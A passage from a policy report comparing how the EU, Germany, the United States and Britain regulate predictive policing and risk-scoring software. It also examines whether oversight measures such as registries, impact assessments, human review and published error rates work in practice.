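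Forecasts of where crime will happen mostly fall outside the ban because they estimate the risk of a location, not of a person. Article 5(1)(d) would not have prohibited the boxes PredPol drew on a map. The ban could apply if police used the map to score residents, since the preamble lists place of residence as an example of a personal characteristic.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Predictions about individuals that the ban does not cover usually count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk policing uses includes software that assesses the risk of someone offending, reoffending or becoming a victim, and software that profiles people during an investigation. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, Pfeffer (2026) takes the view that police data analysis tools already regularly fall into this class.

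Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, keep technical records and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. People must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop the system. A police force must assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Police must register these systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see.

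The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Unless they profile individuals, place forecasts and gunshot detectors, two of the most widely sold kinds of police software, are not on the policing list and are subject to neither the ban nor these duties.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them, so intelligence agencies are largely exempt. Because of the word "exclusively", police should not be able to exempt a tool that they also use for ordinary crime, but the exemption's scope still depends on what counts as national security. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a bill from the German federal government, counts the Federal Criminal Police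 Office's work against terrorism, espionage and sabotage as national security. It does so to justify sending data abroad, not to avoid the AI Act, but the same reading would exempt a system that police used only for counter-terrorism.

### The EU court's passenger data ruling

On 21 June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice restricted machine learning in passenger screening. The case was a challenge by Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, to Belgium's law on passenger name records. The court upheld the EU directive behind the law but interpreted it narrowly.

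The court acknowledged that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found the software had been wrong about at least five of every six people it flagged. It still considered the system suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, because the system had identified some passengers who posed a risk and a person checked each match before anyone acted on it. The court added that the system's suitability depended on those checks working properly. The ruling therefore sets no maximum false positive rate and relies mainly on the reviewers to catch errors.

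*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) argues that the court overlooked automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output, and paid too little attention to whether police databases are accurate and representative. Both criticisms seem right, because a reviewer who compares a passenger with a flawed database may confirm its errors.

The court gave two reasons against using self-learning systems to screen passengers. First, the directive allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria, and a system that can change its criteria or their weights without human intervention doesn't meet that condition. Second, such systems are opaque. If nobody can explain why the software flagged a passenger, the reviewer can't check the match properly and the passenger can't contest it in court.

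Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls this a de facto ban on machine learning. The first reason alone would not amount to a ban, because an agency could train a model once, freeze it and have people approve the result. The second would still rule out many frozen models, because nobody can easily explain a score from hundreds of decision trees. A learned formula with five visible weights might be acceptable, but the court did not say how explainable a model must be.

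It was more specific about human review, requiring agencies to give reviewers clear and objective rules and to let the reviewer's result prevail when it differs from the software's. Criteria must cover signs of innocence as well as guilt, and they can't use protected characteristics such as race or religion. A neutral-looking criterion can still discriminate indirectly, for example if it flags everyone flying from one country. Passengers needn't see the criteria during the administrative stage, but they must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

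The court also limited later searches of the stored records. According to Kuşkonmaz, police investigating serious crime need a reasonable suspicion about the passenger, while for terrorism it is enough that the data could contribute effectively to the case. An independent body must approve each request, and the national units that screen passengers can't give this approval because they take part in investigations themselves. The court accepted the transfer of every passenger's data on flights into and out of the EU, but allowed it on flights within the EU only where strictly necessary.

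### Germany's 2023 ruling on data analysis

The German states of Hesse and Hamburg passed laws allowing police to use software to search their records for connections. Police in Hesse used a platform built on Palantir's Gotham to combine separate databases. On 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own.

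The court treated automated analysis of the data as a separate interference with fundamental rights, which needed its own justification even though the police had collected the data lawfully. It did so because such analysis aims to produce new knowledge and can assemble a nearly full profile of a person, even someone who was only a witness or victim.

How much justification police need depends on what data and methods the law allows. If it allows nearly any data and any method, as Hesse's and Hamburg's laws did, police may use those powers only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. Lawmakers can set a lower threshold if they limit the data or the methods. The court warned that self-learning systems pose particular risks because they may generate their own patterns and become impossible for people to follow. It required special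 safeguards for these systems but did not ban them, whereas the EU court largely banned them for passenger screening.

Both sides of the later debate rely on this ruling. The German government stresses that the court accepted automated analysis in principle. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, stress that the court showed lawmakers in detail how to make the analysis less intrusive, above all through the choice of data. They can't see why lawmakers have made so little use of this guidance.

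### The federal bills of 2026

Some German states already use such platforms, and the federal government wants similar powers for its own police. According to the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzungsstand des Programms P20 im Juni 2026* (2026), the cabinet approved three bills on 29 April 2026. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the state governments, raised no objections to the main police bill on 12 June. The Bundestag first debated the package on 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026), and its interior committee heard from experts on 21 September.

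On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers for automated data analysis as planned. A separate reform, the new Federal Police Act, passed in September, according to n-tv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026).

Section 9b of the main bill would let the Federal Criminal Police Office analyse data in two situations. In the first, facts support a suspicion that someone has committed an offence for which the law permits telephone tapping, and the offence is serious in the particular case. In the second, facts suggest that someone will commit such an offence against the state, people's lives, health or freedom, or important property, within a foreseeable time and in a way that is at least roughly specified. Police could analyse data on suspects, and also on contacts, witnesses and victims unless those people's interests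 outweigh the need for the analysis.

The bill would bar the software from connecting directly to the internet or to registers outside the EU's police data rules, and from making decisions on its own that seriously harm someone. Staff would need special training, and the system would log each search and its target. The office's president, deputy president or an official qualified to be a judge would have to order the analysis. The bill does not require a court order, although the telephone-tapping law from which it takes its list of offences does.

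The companion bill on criminal procedure, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would give investigators similar powers. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, argues that the bill's thresholds are too low and objects that it also requires no judge's order.

Another dispute is over the pooling of data before any search. In its explanatory memorandum, the government argues that police must keep their main databases merged at all times because merging them afresh for each case would take too long. The thresholds would therefore restrict the analysis but not the pooling. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that a permanent pool that includes victims, witnesses and bystanders is a serious interference in itself, and that the powers are unconstitutional because they set no time limits or entry conditions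 for it. The government's argument about speed is plausible during an attack but weaker for an investigation that lasts months.

The government replies that police could analyse only data they already hold lawfully. In the new police network, coloured labels from green to red will show how intrusively the data was originally collected, and the software will compare these labels with the stated reason for each query. The comparison is meant to enforce a rule that police may reuse sensitive data only for sufficiently serious purposes.

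The bill also requires the police to prevent "discriminatory algorithms" from developing or being used, but section 9b doesn't define the term. Since the two common measures of fairness conflict, police could choose the one on which their software does better. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) finds that the bills don't answer important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies.

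Police could also use real personal data to train self-learning systems if anonymising it would take disproportionate effort. Members of parliament from the Left party object that this could include data from tapped phones and informants. The government answers that training leads to no police action against the people in the data. That may be true, but this answer doesn't cover the people the trained model will later assess.

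### The United States: suspicion, federal rules and local bans

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 5(1)(d). The main limit on police is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop a person briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. In Illinois v. Wardlow (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough, although officers may consider it alongside other facts. A place forecast identifies little more than an area where crime is likely, so it shouldn't justify a stop by itself either.

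United States v. Curry (2020) tested how far this rule holds in an emergency. Officers patrolling a part of Richmond, Virginia, where there had been several recent shootings heard gunfire and arrived within a minute. With no description of the shooter, they shone torches on several men who were walking away and told them to lift their shirts. After a struggle with one of the men, Billy Curry, they found a revolver. The federal appeals court for the region ruled nine to six that the stop was unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect Curry in particular.

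The judges argued about predictive policing even though no algorithm had decided whom to stop. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, feared that the ruling would harm predictive policing and leave residents of dangerous neighbourhoods with less protection. Judge Thacker replied that an algorithm is only as good as its data and that predictive policing can disguise racial profiling. Under the ruling, police may still use forecasts to choose where to patrol, but they may not treat everyone they find there as a suspect.

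Courts have been similarly cautious about gunshot detectors. In United States v. Rickmon (2020), another federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car after a ShotSpotter alert, but it also relied on emergency calls, the early hour and the lack of other traffic. It doubted that a single alert would be enough to justify a stop.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which added rules on high-impact AI for federal agencies and gave them a year to comply. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also seek feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, offer people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver.

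Agencies have some room to avoid the "high-impact" definition, because they can describe a score as one input among many and not a principal basis for a decision. The memorandum also exempts national security systems and gives residents no right to sue. It doesn't bind local police, who do most American policing.

Some American cities have set stricter limits by banning predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, was the first, in June 2020. Its council can exempt a technology that it finds is supported by peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and won't perpetuate bias. New Orleans and Oakland adopted bans soon afterwards. Each ban binds only the city that passed it, so a county sheriff or a federal agency can still use forecasts there.

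State laws have mostly dealt with narrower problems. In 2019 Idaho required builders of pretrial risk tools to open their data and records to public inspection, which prevents them from withholding a formula as a trade secret. Since January 2026 California has required police to disclose when AI drafted a report and to keep the first draft, so a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed.

### Britain: data protection, equality and Bridges

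Britain has no equivalent of the EU's ban, so police must apply general laws to each system. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires them to process personal data lawfully, fairly and for a specific purpose, and to assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to properly consider the need to avoid discrimination. The Human Rights Act protects private life, so police need a clear legal basis for intruding on it.

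The Court of Appeal applied all three in August 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. Bridges won on three grounds. The force's policies left officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to set up the cameras. Its data protection assessment did not deal properly with this problem. The force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, but the court held that commercial secrecy did not relieve the police of their own duty to check for bias.

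The court did not find that the software was biased, and it accepted that the intrusion on Bridges was proportionate. A force could therefore use similar technology after better checks and with tighter policies. The judgment can still help people who challenge risk scores, because they raise similar questions about who can be given a score, what officers may do with it, and whether anyone tested it for bias.

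British police could formerly make significant decisions by computer alone only if another law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, allows such decisions more widely, provided that people can learn of them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health, and police can postpone some safeguards to protect an investigation. These rules apply only to decisions in which no person had a meaningful part. The Home Office consulted until February 2026 on a new legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies, but the proposed framework did not cover crime forecasts.

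### A score that sends officers to someone's door

Suppose software combines arrest records, addresses and known associates into a score that estimates each resident's risk of committing violence. Two officers visit everyone who scores above a threshold, though they have no evidence of a new offence. They ask some questions, give a warning and leave.

| | Is this allowed? | Who must be told? | Who can challenge it? |
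|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No, if the score rests solely on profiling. Otherwise it is a high-risk use | The resident on request, with exceptions for investigations | The resident, through a regulator or a court |
| Germany, under the federal bill | Not without suspicion of a listed offence or a specific danger | The resident on request, with similar exceptions | The resident. Some people can also challenge the law itself |
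| United States | Usually, if officers leave when asked | Generally nobody | The resident, mainly over what officers did |
| Britain | Possibly, with a clear policy, a risk assessment and a check for bias | The resident on request, with exceptions | The resident, through the regulator or a court |

In the EU, whether these visits are legal depends on the arrest records. Police could argue that an arrest is an objective fact, so the score doesn't rest solely on profiling. But an arrest three years ago records an old allegation and doesn't suggest that the resident is planning anything now. The preamble to the AI Act refers to reasonable suspicion of involvement in a crime, which favours treating the visits as banned. EU data protection rules might also apply if officers visited everyone flagged by the software without considering each case.

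German courts have treated police warnings of this kind as an interference with the resident's rights, so the visit would need a legal basis separate from the power to analyse data. Section 9b could allow a search that began with one suspect and led police to a friend of that suspect, but it would not allow the Federal Criminal Police Office to score all residents in the hope of finding dangerous ones.

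American law protects residents least against a single polite visit from police. The Supreme Court said in Florida v. Jardines (2013) that officers may approach a house and knock without a warrant, as any visitor may. The resident doesn't have to answer. The law is much stricter if officers search the property, detain someone or refuse to leave. Even then, a remedy can be slow. The Pasco County lawsuit took more than three years to settle.

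British officers can knock on a door without a warrant, so a lawyer would probably challenge the use of software to score people rather than the visit itself. The force would be vulnerable to that challenge if it had no published rule on who gets a score, or if it had bought the software without testing it for racial bias.

A resident must suspect that a score exists before asking for the data. Robert McDaniel learned about Chicago's list only when police visited him. If officers describe such a visit as routine, the resident has no reason to ask. The German court partly avoided this problem in 2023 by allowing people to challenge the laws directly, since they could hardly prove that police had secretly analysed their records.

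### Wider bans or regulated use

Supporters of wider bans argue that the EU's prohibition is too easy to avoid and does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen. Amnesty wants British law to ban these forecasts too, because they can send police to the same communities that biased scores of individuals would target. In Germany, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil liberties organisation, called the draft police bills largely unconstitutional and urged the government not to introduce the proposed powers.

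*Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026) describes the September hearing, where Pia Sombetzki of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that people might withdraw from public life if they feared attracting police attention. She mainly criticized face searches on the internet, which the bills would also allow. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor, called automated data analysis probably the most powerful instrument German lawmakers had considered in 25 years and said it still needed fundamental work.

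Police representatives see the same power as a reason to regulate the software rather than ban it. The BDK (2026), a German detectives' association, argues that investigators need to search large datasets by several criteria at once and see complex connections, particularly when events move fast. Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, told the hearing that the proposed powers were up to date and welcomed wording that doesn't tie them to one technology. Supporters of risk scores can also argue that the alternative, officers' own judgement, is harder to inspect.

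These arguments often concern different tools. The detectives' case is strongest for searching existing records after a crime, when investigators can check a suggested link against other evidence. It gives little support for scoring people whom nobody suspects. The evidence against risk scores doesn't mean that detectives should search ten databases by hand. Lawmakers could allow the searches and still forbid police to visit, stop or investigate people solely because of a score.

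Lawmakers could also change who has to prove that a system is acceptable. In Santa Cruz, police can't use predictive software until the elected city council accepts the evidence for it in public. Under the federal memo M-25-21, the agency that wants the system runs the tests, judges the results and can grant itself a waiver.

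## Whether oversight measures work in practice

Rules protect people only if agencies follow them and the required checks catch errors. Inventories and registries let outsiders learn that a system exists. Impact assessments and tests should find problems before the system harms anyone, and human review should stop individual mistakes. Notice lets people dispute mistakes that affect them. We have more evidence on whether US federal agencies comply than on most of these measures, because memorandum M-25-21 set a deadline.

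### The April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for each high-impact use of AI or end that use. Just Security notes that an earlier memorandum had already told agencies to stop using non-compliant systems from December 2024.

The FBI disclosed nine high-impact uses in the inventory published in January 2026. All nine were already deployed, but the FBI had not completed the risk requirements for any of them. According to MeriTalk, the impact assessments and the work on fail-safes and monitoring were unfinished. Other parts of the Justice Department reported much the same. In August, FedScoop reported that the department had missed the deadline and still hadn't posted an updated inventory. Without an update, outsiders can't tell whether the FBI has since finished the work, obtained waivers or switched off any of the nine systems.

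Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said that a review board tests each use in several environments and that some go "back to the drawing board". According to Biometric Update, the FBI complained in a 2024 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general that vendors build AI into products without giving buyers the technical details needed to verify it. Eight of the nine systems appear to come from vendors. The missing details make it hard to understand why a system makes errors, but agencies can still count the errors. Under M-25-21, agencies that lack the code are expected to test a system by feeding it cases and examining the answers.

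DHS exempted many of its systems from these requirements. The memorandum presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but officials can decide that a particular use isn't. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department classed as high-impact and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but then exempted. The department usually explained that the software only supports a decision and is not the principal basis for it.

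One exempted tool is ELITE, a Palantir product that helps immigration officers extract information from documents such as warrants and criminal records. DHS argues that it produces only addresses in a standard format. This argument fits the memorandum's wording, but an error could still send officers to the wrong address. Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, remained classified as high-impact. Agents had used it since May 2025, but by January 2026 ICE had not finished its impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or created a way for people to appeal.

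Other departments also reclassified uses. For *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. Some, including the Labor and State departments, had met it, others had reclassified uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed it. The Department of Energy had reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses. Reclassifying a system can fairly correct an overcautious label, but it also removes the duty to test, so agencies that do it should publish their reasons in enough detail for others to check.

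The updated DHS AI policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even the bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

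### Britain's unfinished registry

British police have published far less about their algorithms than American federal agencies. Britain has a standard form for public bodies to explain their algorithms, but police forces don't have to use it, and only two completed forms from the police had appeared by 2025. When a member of parliament asked for a list of companies supplying AI to the police, the minister replied that forces buy their own tools, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Crime Agency and Police* (2026).

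Academics have compiled their own lists of AI tools used in criminal justice. The Probable Futures project mapped 70 across policing, prosecution, prisons and probation in England and Wales. Statewatch's *England and Wales* reports that at least 27 were in active use and another 27 had been through trials. In the United States, a Georgetown University laboratory has launched a similar public tracker for criminal justice, according to StateScoop (2026). These projects don't depend on agencies being willing to list their own systems, but researchers can miss tools that nobody has mentioned in public.

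PoliceAI is developing the official registry with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. The government promised a first version by autumn 2026, but there was no public sign of it by early December. For each tool, forces will have to state what it does, why they use it, what risks they have identified, how they reduce those risks and how they checked the tool's reliability before use.

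The registry may have gaps. Its disclosure policy is likely to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law, which cover matters such as investigations and commercial interests. The factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* says the government "expects" every chief constable to complete the registry and "will act" if they don't, but it doesn't specify a penalty. A more basic weakness is that the planned entries don't include error rates, so a force could describe its safeguards against false alarms without revealing how many false alarms it had.

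Police can at least take part in a public register, as they do in the Netherlands. The Algorithm Register's *Police GPT* (2026) covers a chatbot that Dutch officers use to search internal documents and rewrite text. The entry gives the tool's status and start date and lists its reviews, including a data protection assessment and an ethics check. Such a chatbot is easy to disclose, though, and a register is more useful if it also covers systems that influence whom officers stop.

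### Impact assessments and tests

An impact assessment requires a force to consider foreseeable harms that an accuracy test would not reveal, such as who could end up on a watchlist. But the people who write it usually work for the organisation that wants the system. In the Bridges case, the court found South Wales Police's assessment deficient. Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, found gaps concerning surveillance, transparency and staff consultation in the assessment for a trial of Palantir's software at London's Metropolitan Police. In both cases outsiders found the weaknesses by reading the document, which is a good reason to publish assessments before forces start using a system.

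Tests can find errors that nobody foresaw. *Predictive Use of Artificial Intelligence in Policing*, a guide for police, warns that vendors' claims generally lack independent scientific testing, which secret commercial methods make harder. PoliceAI plans to run a laboratory to test commercial and open-source models, and a closed environment where forces can try them on data before using them in operations. This should help smaller forces, which can't each employ specialists to test the same product. Chief officers will still decide whether to use a tool that does badly in these tests.

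Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments in March 2026 after seeing the results of a study it had commissioned. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that the force's threshold avoided falsely identifying Black people, but the system missed wanted people who were not Black more often, so Black people on the watchlist were more likely to be caught. Counting only false alarms would not have revealed this difference, so testers also need to measure recall for each group. The force learned of the problem after it had already begun using the system on the public.

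Audits usually come even later. Chicago's inspector general published the damaging review of the city's risk scores in 2020, after the police had stopped using them. An audit this late can help other cities avoid the same mistakes, but it does little for people whose scores were wrong for years.

### How well people check a machine

Agencies rely on human review more than on any other safeguard. Reviewers can fail by accepting wrong advice, rejecting good advice or missing a real threat among many false alarms.

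The clearest figure for the first kind of failure comes from medicine. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled studies of software that advises clinicians. When the advice was wrong, clinicians who received it were 26 per cent more likely to make a wrong decision than those without it. The effect was substantial, but clinicians were far from following the advice every time.

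Police officers seem to follow software's advice selectively. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not increase their trust. Officers who rely on their own judgement in this way may catch the software's mistakes, but they may also reject correct advice. Similarly, in the 2025 experiment with Colombian police captains, those who most needed the algorithm's advice overrode it.

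Reviewers can also add bias to a score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online workers to predict the behaviour of real defendants with and without a risk score. Seeing the score led them to raise their predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The size of the effect may differ among judges and police.

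A scandal over discrimination may make officials more careful, though the effect could fade. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that Dutch citizens followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this among 1,345 civil servants surveyed shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks. They suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to bias.

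Reviewers may also miss a larger share of real threats when such threats are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images resembling scanned luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In the earlier example of 10 million people, about 1 per cent of the people flagged were plotters. If analysts missed 30 per cent of the flagged plotters instead of 10 per cent, they would recognise about 69 instead of 89. This is only an illustration, because reading a file is different from searching an image. However, a reviewer who has dismissed 99 alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false.

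Specialist training can improve how well people check face recognition results. In *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people who had to pick the right face from a list produced by software. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students, and participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Highly trained specialists did better by 20 percentage points. Daily practice was not enough, perhaps because officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong.

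Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people accepted wrong advice less often when they had to decide for themselves before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it. They also liked these designs least. A force that adopted one would have to resist complaints that it slowed people down. If reviewers decided first, the force would also need to record those initial decisions, so it could check how often the software changed their minds and whether the changes were improvements.

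Agencies could also test reviewers during ordinary work. Airports insert fictional images of weapons among the scanned bags so managers can count how many each screener misses. An agency could do the same with realistic invented tips, provided it removed them before anyone acted on them. This would measure the reviewers' miss rate, which few agencies appear to know.

Besides good judgement, reviewers need time to check, evidence independent of the software, and a way to stop everyone else from acting. Review failed at Kenwood High School, where staff cancelled a false weapon alert but police still came, and at West Midlands Police, where nobody looked up a football match that software had invented.

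### What a mixed British group would accept

Jorgensen and colleagues asked which uses of AI should go ahead at all. They brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day. The participants worked in small mixed groups and rated 13 uses as low risk, medium risk (acceptable only in specific settings with rigorous checks) or unacceptable. The organisers asked them to pay particular attention to racial bias. Not every group rated every use. The table shows six of the 13 uses.

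| Use | Ratings by groups | Main conditions or objections |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising and analysing reports | 1 low, 2 medium | Officers must verify the text and answer for it |
| Forecasting crime hot spots | 3 medium | Don't rely on arrest records or aim for more arrests |
| Live facial recognition | 3 medium | Serious crime only, with checks on bias and the watchlist |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 medium, 2 unacceptable | Only as one factor among several |
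| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 medium, 3 unacceptable | Bias, over-reliance and harm to victims |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 4 unacceptable | The idea itself |

The researchers write that participants rejected only three uses outright (the bottom three rows). That overstates the agreement, because most of the groups that rated victim prediction considered it acceptable with rigorous checks. Participants unanimously rejected only predictions of reoffending. They doubted that these predictions would prevent any crime, and some suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work.

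More surprisingly, they accepted hot spot forecasts. They considered planning patrols a legitimate aim and wanted police to share the maps with other agencies and draw on more than crime records. Several of their conditions would be hard to meet with existing products, since a map built mostly from recorded crime has the same gaps as those records. For facial recognition, they also wanted to know who was on the watchlist, where police used the cameras and what happened after each match.

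The study is good evidence of how informed people reason about these tools, but we can infer little from it about what the public wants. The organisers recruited mainly through the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce racial disparities, so people who refuse to work with the police were absent. Half the participants came from the police, and one of the researchers was a paid contractor for the Metropolitan Police. All groups discussed the uses in the same order, which may have affected later ratings. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work as support for adopting any tool would be a misuse of it. They also warn against applying the ratings abroad, because a mistaken match is more dangerous where officers routinely carry guns.

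### Notice and outside bodies

Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for police to notify everyone affected by an AI-assisted decision and give them enough information to challenge it. Most of the evidence for requiring notice comes from individual cases. The Montana driver, for instance, would probably never have known that the Border Patrol had examined his finances if he had not been prosecuted.

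Police could tell people afterwards about a covert check that followed an algorithm's alert, as German investigators normally must after tapping someone's phone. Immediate notice could ruin an investigation. Even delayed notice would not address misses, because a woman whose risk a system has underrated can't easily contest the rating if she learns only that police assessed her case.

Outside bodies can look for errors on behalf of people who don't know about them. Their best-known British success came in 2020. *WIRED* reported that developers of a model meant to predict serious gun and knife violence had found a coding error. Correcting it cut the claimed accuracy from up to 75 per cent to below 20 per cent. The ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police had asked to see results and refused to support the model in that form, and police never used it in operations. The developers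 found the error themselves, but the committee made it harder to continue with the model despite the error.

Other forces are copying the idea. Cambridgeshire is getting an independent panel of experts to examine its police force's use of AI (Elworthy, 2026, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*). How well such panels work depends on the information they receive, and most can only advise. National oversight is also limited. Statewatch reports that William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, said his office had found "no evidence" of forces following a national decision-making model for buying technology. Liberty wants a regulator with the power to enforce standards. The parliamentary inquiry that opened in November can question ministers and police chiefs in public, but it can't order a force to stop using a tool.

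### What a useful record would contain

All these checks would work better if police published what happened after each system's alerts, not just a description of the safeguards. A useful record would need five kinds of figures for each system and year.

| What to publish | What readers could work out |
|---|---|
| Cases searched, alerts sent and any change of threshold | How much the software flags, and whether a change came from new settings |
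| Alerts confirmed, shown to be wrong and unconfirmed, counted separately | The lowest and highest possible precision |
| Known misses, and results from a random sample of unflagged cases | An estimate of recall |
| Errors by ethnic group, sex and age, with the number of people searched in each | Whether false alarms or misses fall more heavily on one group |
| Stops, searches, visits, arrests and charges, including cases with no further action | What happened to people after right and wrong alerts |

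The German figures on air passengers cover much of the first and last rows, but not misses or errors by group. San Jose's gunshot records separate false alerts from undetermined ones. Durham's police could count HART's misses because they followed up everyone the tool had scored, but they had no data on ethnicity. Each of these records is incomplete, but together they show that most of the figures can be collected.

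Forces would also need a common rule for what counts as confirmed. Otherwise a force with a generous rule, as in Fayetteville, would appear to have better software. The record should also include alerts that led to nothing, even if an officer gave another reason for a stop.

Error rates by group are the hardest to measure well. If a system wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless people in one group and 15 per cent in another, a force would need about 680 harmless people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.15 per cent, it would need about 78,000 from each. Many forces would never reach such numbers alone, so PoliceAI could help by combining results from forces that use the same software with the same threshold.

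### Whether publication would help offenders

Police often object that disclosure would help offenders avoid detection. The objection is sound for some details. People who knew which words trigger an alert could avoid using them, and burglars who saw tonight's crime forecast would know where to expect a patrol.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for error rates, because knowing that 60 per cent of last year's alerts were false doesn't tell anyone how to avoid triggering one. Germany keeps its criteria for screening passengers secret but publishes how many people the software flags and how many hits remain after review. Police could likewise keep forecast maps private until the period they cover has passed, then release them so that researchers could check them against recorded crime.

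Even totals can reveal sensitive information. If a city published that its gunshot sensors missed most shots in one district, a gunman might go there. A recall figure based on seven cases, as in the NSA's test on couriers, could reveal how much an agency knows about a small group. Police can reduce these risks by publishing figures for larger areas, delaying publication or combining several years of data. If that would still be dangerous, an inspector with security clearance could examine the full record and publish a judgement on whether the error rates are acceptable.

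That arrangement requires more trust from the public, so it should be reserved for cases where an agency can explain how a particular figure would help an offender. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for it, because although a vendor's code may be valuable property, the number of times police sent armed officers to the wrong person because of its product is information about what the police did.
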